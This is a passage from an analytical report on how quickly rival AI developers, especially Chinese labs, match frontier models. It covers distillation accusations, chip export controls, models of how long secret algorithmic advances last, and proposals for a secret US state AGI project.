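Published methods can help leading developers as much as their rivals. Epoch AI points out that large American laboratories also read the academic literature, and can copy a Chinese developer's methods as easily as a Chinese developer can copy theirs. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* reports that Western researchers have adopted some of DeepSeek's published efficiency techniques.

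According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, rivals can also save money by waiting. Leading laboratories pay high prices for the newest training data and for simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later, at far lower prices, though nobody has measured how much this saves.

### Knowing that it can be done

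OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1, but its announcement showed rivals that the approach worked. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks. If that is true, Anthropic spent very little of the 5.4 months between o1-preview and its matching model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working out the method. Two weeks is so short that Anthropic had probably already been working on something similar. Although the claim is hearsay, it shows how much the lag between two releases could overstate the time needed to reproduce a method.

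An announcement can also change what a company works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a person familiar with DeepSeek who said that, without ChatGPT, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. The claim comes from one unnamed source, but it fits Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 brought forward work at DeepMind and Google by about six months.

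### Parallel work

Some developers matched a landmark model without learning much from it. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The companies were building on the same public research with similar chips, so it is not surprising that they reached similar results at about the same time.

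Companies with the most compute are probably best placed to make the same discoveries independently, because testing ideas takes a lot of it. Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and notes that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This advantage would help explain why the leading American companies have typically matched one another within about seven weeks.

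### Staff moves, leaks and theft

Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and some move from richer laboratories to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral. But higher pay draws researchers to the richer laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

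Meta may be the best example of a company returning to the frontier by hiring. It recruited heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs, then made up more than a year of lag with a single model, Muse Spark. Meta also had a great deal of compute, so the new staff were not the only reason it caught up.

There are no public figures on how much knowledge spreads this way. For a rough sense of scale, Epoch AI cites economic research which found that when other firms in a similar field raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, so this only suggests that the effect is real but moderate.

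Leaks such as the rumours about GPT-4's design and the reports about Q* did not clearly help anyone build a matching model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. There is no public evidence that theft produced any of the matching models in the table, but this is weak reassurance because successful thieves and embarrassed victims have little reason to publicise a theft.

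### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their models' weights, but distillation doesn't require the weights, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat the use of their models to train direct competitors as a breach of contract. Distillation originally meant only training a smaller model on all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible next words, which outside customers generally cannot see.

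Distillation is useful because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. A model may have to attempt a hard problem many times before solving it, but another model can learn directly from the finished solution. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. As they do more of this training, rivals save more compute by copying the results.

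DeepSeek tested how well this works by training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

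The larger Qwen models kept most of R1's math ability and somewhat less of its science ability. The smallest lost most of both, so a developer still needs to train a fairly large model of its own.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of general ability several-fold. The saving varies widely between tests. In DeepSeek's experiment, it was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. For broader ability, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI calls its evidence weak and warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere.

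### The accusations of February 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used the answers to improve their own models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought, according to Anthropic | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
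| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130 billion |

The last column uses AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate, cited by Epoch AI, of the length of an exchange. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen used only about 4 billion tokens, so Moonshot and MiniMax would have had plenty of material. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, so unless it had other sources, distillation from Claude probably explains little of its progress.

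Anthropic also said it detected MiniMax's distillation while it was still happening, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is right, a distiller can start collecting data from a new model almost immediately.

The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on those either.

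Moonshot did deny a later claim that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That denial doesn't address the February accusation, which concerned earlier activity. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers found the evidence about K3 lacking. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the claim and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

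Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and the company used its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents provides better, independent evidence that the practice is widespread. The documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describe Chinese researchers using American models to write answers and code, and companies building software to automate the process. They make the accusations more plausible but don't confirm the figures for any of the three companies.

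The figures grew over the year. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk.

Not every Chinese company relies on distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from using it on other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to take the lead.

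### The compute gap

According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. In April 2026 the group argued that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If a new technique helps both sides equally, the richer one is still ten times ahead, so only advantages that favour the poorer side can close the gap.

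Copying published or leaked methods doesn't clearly favour leaders or rivals, and it takes time. Even a rival that understood a new model perfectly on its release date might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Distillation favours poorer developers, but Epoch AI guesses that it saves less than tenfold.

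DeepSeek's R1 seems to contradict this argument. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, yet it matched o1 in mathematics in 4.3 months. The estimate for o1 is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute for the reasoning stage.

According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP put the American compute advantage at 16-fold, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds just over three months. This rate is only a rough guide to individual models, because IFP compared the laboratories' total compute. DeepSeek-V2 fits the rate, having matched GPT-4 after 14 months with a twentieth of the compute, but R1 was much faster than it implies.

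R1 caught up quickly partly because reasoning models were new. The reinforcement learning took little compute at that stage, so a company with ten times as much had little advantage. Epoch AI allows for such exceptions after a major breakthrough. R1 also caught up only on a narrow range of tasks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese developers took about twice as long to match the full o1 as R1 had, and nearly a year from o3's announcement to match o3.

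Epoch AI's argument therefore holds, as long as it is about keeping level with the frontier. A rival with a tenth of the compute can match a particular result some months later, but by then the leader has usually advanced further. Leading Chinese researchers have been similarly cautious. Mint reported that in January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

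IFP also estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. At IFP's rate, that equals a fourfold saving in compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold". The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

### Tighter limits on chips and distillation

In the autumn of 2026, the US government and American AI companies restricted two of the main ways Chinese developers had kept up. Many rent advanced American chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data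 centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would take nearly three years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model on 512 chips of similar speed. The rule therefore hinders training a large new model much more than improving an existing one on the scale of R1.

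Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have also strengthened their defences against distillation. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects some to find ways round the new measures. ChinaTalk argues that hiding the reasoning protects coding ability less than mathematical ability, because customers still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. A rival can train on those and test which code works.

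Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks Chinese developers' lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. A Korean news report from SBS (*"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*) includes another estimate of the lag without distillation, from inside DeepSeek, but it relies on a single unnamed source. Anthropic has claimed that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls.

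| Estimate | Current lag (months) | Lag without distillation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | 6.5 | 13 |
| Khan | 3 to 6 | Almost double |
| DeepSeek, internal | 3 to 6 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Not given | 12 to 24, with tighter chip controls too |

Anthropic, which wants both policies, gives the highest range. The other estimates imply that ending distillation would add roughly three to seven months. None of these estimates has been properly tested yet, because the defences are recent and incomplete.

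The evidence that the restrictions have already delayed Chinese models comes mostly from unnamed people. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but released only a smaller update, GLM-5.4, that month. According to The Business Times, one person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on chips, but the rule took effect too late in November to explain why Z.ai was already behind. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as Z.ai's existing model, which could have caused delays by itself.

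A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed it too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use NVIDIA chips in Indonesia. It may try Chinese chips, but these have caused delays before. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported in August that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

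One insider estimates that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027 if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot's usual six-month schedule would put the release in January 2027, so K4 is not late yet.

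## Estimating how long a secret advance stays useful

Every lag so far starts on the day a developer announced its result, but a secret is useful from the day its owner can act on it. A simple estimate of its useful lifetime adds the two periods together:

useful lifetime ≈ hold time + replication lag

The table applies this to four landmark models for which there is some evidence of an earlier start.

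| Landmark | Start of the hold time | Hold time (months) | Matching model | Lag (months) | Sum (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019, Cottier's guess for the end of training | 7 | Gopher | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 7 | Claude 3 Opus | 12 | 19 |
| o1 | November 2023, first reports of Q* | 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026, first internal use of an early version | 1.4 | GPT-5.5 (one security test) | Under 1 | About 2 |

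### How firm the dates are

The starting point of August 2022 is fairly secure, because OpenAI published it as the date GPT-4 finished training. The estimate falls to 18 months if Google's Gemini Ultra, released to the public on 8 February 2024, counts as the match. But OpenAI must have had its methods before training began. If the run took three months, those methods were about 22 months old when Anthropic caught up.

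The start date for o1 is much less certain, because nobody has confirmed that Q* already used the method behind o1. If OpenAI didn't have the method until July 2024, when Reuters described the Strawberry project, the sum is about six months. If the work was already well advanced when Reuters first heard of it, the 14-month estimate is too short.

The end dates are uncertain too, because a rival has an advance before it releases a model that uses it. DeepMind finished training Gopher a year before announcing it, so OpenAI's advantage with GPT-3 lasted about 14 months, not the 26 months implied by the announcement date. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its website two months before it released R1, which would cut the estimate for o1 to 12 months. Anthropic must also have had Claude 3 Opus for some time before releasing it in March 2024.

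The sums also describe whole models, which combine many methods with a lot of computing power. Rivals probably spent much of GPT-4's 19 months getting chips, so 19 months is probably too high an estimate of how long any one of OpenAI's methods stayed useful.

### Four ways to lose a secret

A rival can get an advance by discovering it independently, through a leak (including from staff who change jobs), by theft, or by studying the released product. Suppose that each channel has a constant chance of ending the secret in any given month, however old the secret is, and that the four work independently. Their rates then add up:

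expected lifetime = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

With a total rate of one-twelfth per month, secrets would last 12 months on average. Half would last less than 8.3 months, and 14 per cent would last more than two years.

If a developer closes channels that carry a share s of the total rate, the new lifetime is the old one divided by 1 − s. A 12-month lifetime becomes 15 months if the developer removes a fifth of the rate, 24 months if it removes half, and 48 months if it removes three-quarters.

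Secrecy cannot stop a rival from having the same idea, so independent discovery limits how long a secret advance stays useful. If independent discovery accounts for half the total rate at which rivals match the advance, perfect protection against everything else gives at most 24 months.

Nobody knows the real shares, because the cases show that rivals have used several of these channels but not how often each one works. Even the total rate is poorly known. If GPT-4 and o1 were two random draws from this model, with lifetimes of 19 and 14 months, the best estimate of the average would be about 16 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 months to nearly 8 years.

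The number of rivals also matters. If four equally capable rivals, working separately, would each need 24 months on average to match an advance, the first would match it after six months on average. A secret can therefore last much less time against the whole field than against one particular competitor.

Constant rates are also an assumption. An announcement, for example, probably raises them sharply. Some delays also hardly depend on secrecy. If a rival needs 3 of the 12 months to train a model once it knows the method, halving the total rate doubles only the other 9, so the lifetime becomes 21 months instead of 24.

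### How fast technology leaks in other industries

Economists have asked companies how long their secrets last. The best-known survey, which Edwin Mansfield published in 1985, covered 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year.

According to *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021), the sample was random and covered firms in 13 manufacturing industries that did a lot of research. The paper also says that the one-year figure for detailed information runs from when the firm had developed the product. GPT-4 fits this figure well. SemiAnalysis published its unconfirmed account of the model's design in July 2023, 11 months after training ended.

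Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen also analysed a 2014 survey that asked small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, similar questions. Of 423 firms that did research, 65 per cent said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. The 82 that estimated how long this took gave an average of 14.9 months, so leaks had not obviously become faster despite three decades of better communications.

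The answers also provide a rough test of the constant-rate assumption. The table compares them with two models with the same average. In the second model, the risk of a leak starts at zero and grows in proportion to the secret's age.

| Time until the leak | Flemish firms (%) | Constant rate (%) | Steadily rising rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 10 | 33 | 12 |
| 6 to 12 months | 32 | 22 | 28 |
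| 12 to 18 months | 28 | 15 | 28 |
| 18 months or more | 30 | 30 | 32 |

The rising rate fits much better than the constant one. New secrets were safer than a constant rate implies, perhaps because few people knew about them at first and more learned of them as the project grew. Closing channels is less valuable than it would be under a constant rate, because the lifetime grows only with the square root of the factor by which the risk falls. Halving the risk raises a 12-month lifetime to 17 months, and cutting it by a fifth raises it to about 13.

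This evidence is thin. In trial interviews, firms struggled to answer the timing question even roughly, and many probably rounded to a year or 18 months. The average also leaves out the 35 per cent of firms that reported no leak, so it is probably too short for research secrets in general. An average of replication lags similarly leaves out landmarks that nobody has matched.

A rival that learns a secret through a leak still has to build the product. Among the Flemish firms, a leak raised the chance of later imitation by about 17 percentage points. The 97 firms that could date an imitation said it came an average of 19 months after their product's launch. This delay is the closest industrial equivalent of a replication lag, and is longer than most lags for AI models since 2023.

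Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises an earlier study of 48 new products, in which imitators on average took 70 per cent as long as the innovator and spent 65 per cent as much. The figures varied widely, and for about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that was not in its patents.

Copying a language model can be far cheaper than that. By Cottier's estimates, Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute for OPT-175B as OpenAI had for GPT-3, mostly because newer chips were available. Makers of chemicals and machinery in Mansfield's day could not expect their main input to get several times better within two years. His figures are therefore a better guide to how information spreads than to how fast an AI developer can use it.

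### When general progress catches up

Even a secret that never gets out loses some of its value, because rivals find other ways to save compute. Suppose an advance lets its owner reach a given capability with m times less training compute, and a rival's other methods improve by a factor of g every year. After t years the rival has gained a factor of gᵗ, so it has made up for the secret when gᵗ = m, which gives:

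t = ln m / ln g

An advance worth a factor of three in compute is realistic, since Chinchilla's method would have saved about that much on GPT-3. A factor of ten is plausible for a major breakthrough. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly that much on tests such as GPQA.

Published estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or roughly a threefold gain a year. Ho and colleagues put the gain at sixfold. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a median of 16 and a weighted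 average of about 60. The newsletter essay reviews the evidence and offers a guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

| Rival's yearly gain (g) | Source | Months to offset m = 3 | Months to offset m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 12 | 25 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's newsletter | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 5 | 10 |
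| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 3 | 7 |

These times show when a rival could match the first model the leader built with the secret, but by then the leader may have a better one. If the leader adopts the same general improvements as everyone else, it still needs m times less compute than the rival, and it stays ahead by the number of months in the table until the rival learns the secret or finds an equivalent.

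The rival can also buy more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A rival that improved its methods threefold a year but could not get more chips would need 12 months to offset an advance worth a factor of three. If its training compute also grew 4.1-fold a year, it would need about 5 months.

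General progress also limits what better secrecy can achieve. If the four channels alone would end a secret after an average of L months, and general progress would offset its advantage after T months, the average time until either happens is L(1 − e^(−T/L)) months, assuming constant rates. The next table shows the effect of doubling L from 12 to 24 months.

| Value of the advance (m) | Rival's yearly gain (g) | Average with L = 12 (months) | Average with L = 24 (months) |
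|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 8.7 | 11.4 |

Doubling the protection adds less than two months for the smaller advance and about three to five months for the larger one. Strong secrecy is most valuable for advances so large that ordinary progress takes years to offset them. The observed sums for GPT-4 and o1 already include the effects of general progress, so they should not be used for L.

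### Why the estimates of progress differ

The estimates cover partly different things. The threefold figure is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The higher estimates use newer models and include some gains from later stages, such as learning to reason.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation, so the higher rates suit a secret inside a model that rivals can use. A rate nearer 3 or 6 is more appropriate for a model that its developer keeps entirely internal and that has no equal elsewhere.

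The highest figures are also the least reliable. For each of about a dozen scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI took the models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. Some lines are fitted to only two or three models. By these estimates, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of between 2 and almost 30,000 a year, and the steepest line covers less than seven months of releases.

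A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is the better summary, though it still depends on public benchmarks, and developers may have tailored their newer models to those. The author's overall forecast was 20× per year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

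The statistical model behind the threefold figure assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

Comparing two models with about the same training compute avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU. Epoch AI derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison and other GPT models. The result comes from only one test, but it supports the lower estimates, at least for the general knowledge that MMLU measures.

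### Advances that need large-scale computing

The formula treats m as a fixed number, but some advances save more as a developer trains larger models. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much extra compute it then needed.

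Most components each saved less than a factor of two, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. Even after adding other advances from the literature, the group could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small models. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A secret advance may likewise lose some of its value as rivals fix the same inefficiency in other ways.

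By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which it replaced, grew with compute. In Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This happens when a model's error falls faster with compute under the new design than under the old one. If the reducible part of the error falls as C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, with β larger than α, the compute saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the saving by about 2.6.

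Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. The move from LSTMs to early transformers explains a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data explains a further factor of 3.7. Together, those two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that progress has favoured large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it conclusive. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results were extrapolated to 10²³. It thinks better training data may explain much of the measured progress instead. There seems to be good evidence that some advances depend on scale, but not for how much of the total progress they account for.

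How long a scale-dependent advance stays useful depends on the rival's chips as well as its knowledge. A rival with little compute gains little from learning the secret. It may also struggle to discover the secret independently, because small experiments give misleading results. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others seem useless on small models and help only on large ones. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

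General progress would also be slower for such a rival. A gain of less than a hundredfold over the 11 years to 2023 is at most 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the rival would need more than two and a half years to offset a threefold advance, and at least five and a half to offset a tenfold one. This is an extreme case, since the models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than those of any serious competitor. The times for DeepSeek or Moonshot would fall between these and the ones in the earlier table.

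Limited compute also constrains the leader. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. A laboratory could then make a large advance but get little from it until it had more chips, and rivals would have that time to discover it themselves.

### One secret and a stream of them

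A developer can stay ahead even if none of its secrets lasts long. Suppose it makes an advance every six months, each one cuts the compute it needs to a third, and rivals learn each one after 12 months. At any time it has two advances that they lack. If the savings multiply, it needs a ninth as much compute as they do, and it keeps this lead as long as it continues to make advances at this pace.

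The number of advances a developer uses that its rivals lack equals the lifetime of each advance divided by the time between advances. Doubling the lifetime to 24 months would raise the number from two to four, and the advantage from 9-fold to 81-fold. Making advances twice as often would have the same effect. The real gains would probably be smaller, because savings overlapped in the MIT experiments.

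A single theft matters less if the developer keeps making new advances. If a thief copied both current advances on one day, the developer would lose its advantage, but it would have one new advance within six months and two within a year. Only a rival with continuing access to the research could stay close, and even that rival would need time to use what it learned. If this took three months, the time Epoch AI allows for a training run, the rival would still lack the newest advance half the time.

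The record of Chinese developers is consistent with this. They matched GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 in turn, yet the best American model was usually still several months ahead. A stream of secret methods could explain that lead, but American developers also had far more compute.

A developer keeps its lead only while it keeps making new advances. If the developer in the example stopped, it would have one advance left after six months and none after a year. A pause in research, or a long period without an important finding, would therefore reduce its lead as much as a serious leak would.

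## What secrecy inside a state project would change

A company can keep its methods secret, but a government can also vet researchers, imprison leakers and decide who gets AI chips. Several people have therefore proposed a state project, a government-led programme to build the most advanced AI under national-security secrecy. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which could do it far better.

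### The proposals and what exists

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked it to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy, according to Martina and Tong's *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024). The leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, which sounds more like defence procurement than a secret laboratory.

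Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that June in *IV. The Project*, one of his Situational Awareness essays. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers working at a secure location. He thought a joint venture between the government, AI laboratories and cloud companies was more likely than outright nationalisation.

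*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal way for the US government to stop anyone else from training a frontier model, which is to claim most of the computing power under the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services and make companies accept defence contracts, so the government would not have to buy the companies.

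No such project is publicly known as of December 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essays' forecasts in May and found that the laboratories had not merged and that the government had not used the Act for such a project. Some of the forecasts' deadlines have yet to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers chip exports and AI safety bills but mentions no state AGI project. A classified programme could exist without appearing in either.

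The public programme that sounds most similar is the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* describes it as a $1 billion effort to build an AI platform for scientific research, with Japan paying half. Universities and companies are also taking part. The programme is meant to apply AI to fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and the description does not mention classifying how AI companies train their models.

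Most of the newer measures concern oversight. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI policy and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Those are due around the start of February 2027. The force will consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a separate unit in November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals.

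The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission seems to have shifted its attention towards chips. The AI chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about China's attempt to control the whole technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the Commission found China still had much less computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions.

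### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

In *Lock Down the Labs*, another of the Situational Awareness essays, Aschenbrenner says a spy could steal a model's weights or what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI. He thought the secrets needed protection sooner, because laboratories were already developing methods they would use for years, while the models of 2024 would soon be out of date.

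He estimated that better methods were reducing the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year, not counting improvements in later stages of training. He concluded that American laboratories could gain an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute if they kept their secrets. Without those later-stage improvements, a tenfold advantage would take two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage would take four. He guessed that export controls, by comparison, raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs about threefold.

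Aschenbrenner expected secrets to become more important. Leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and he thought they would soon run short of text to train on. Further progress would then depend on new methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, and a rival without those methods would be unable to advance, however many chips it had.

He also thought that laboratories leaked constantly. Thousands of people knew the most important secrets, and employers did almost nothing to vet them or limit what each could see. Staff stored their work on online services that were easy to hack, and talked about it at parties. A Chinese company could also hire one of these employees for, say, $100 million.

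Still, he thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough. Employees of trading firms such as Jane Street had told him they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet those firms have kept it.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, reach similar conclusions after interviewing more than 100 specialists. Researchers told them that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

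### The case that secrets don't last

The main counterargument is that rivals will make the same discoveries anyway. Cottier's guess of about six months for GPT-3 fits this view, as does Epoch AI's work on parallel discoveries and staff moves, which also suggests that compute matters more than copying.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal view from a member of staff at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that if AGI comes soon, other Western and perhaps Chinese groups will very likely build it less than a year after the first company does, even if that company has perfect security. It allows that the gap could be up to two years. This scenario assumes that no company has a crucial secret, and the two sides disagree in large part about whether one will.

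Other critics object to the race itself. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027. *Against Aschenbrenner* contends that Aschenbrenner puts national security above everything else and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. These objections matter for whether a government should start a project, but they do not help estimate how long its secrets would last.

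### How the two cases fit the measured lags

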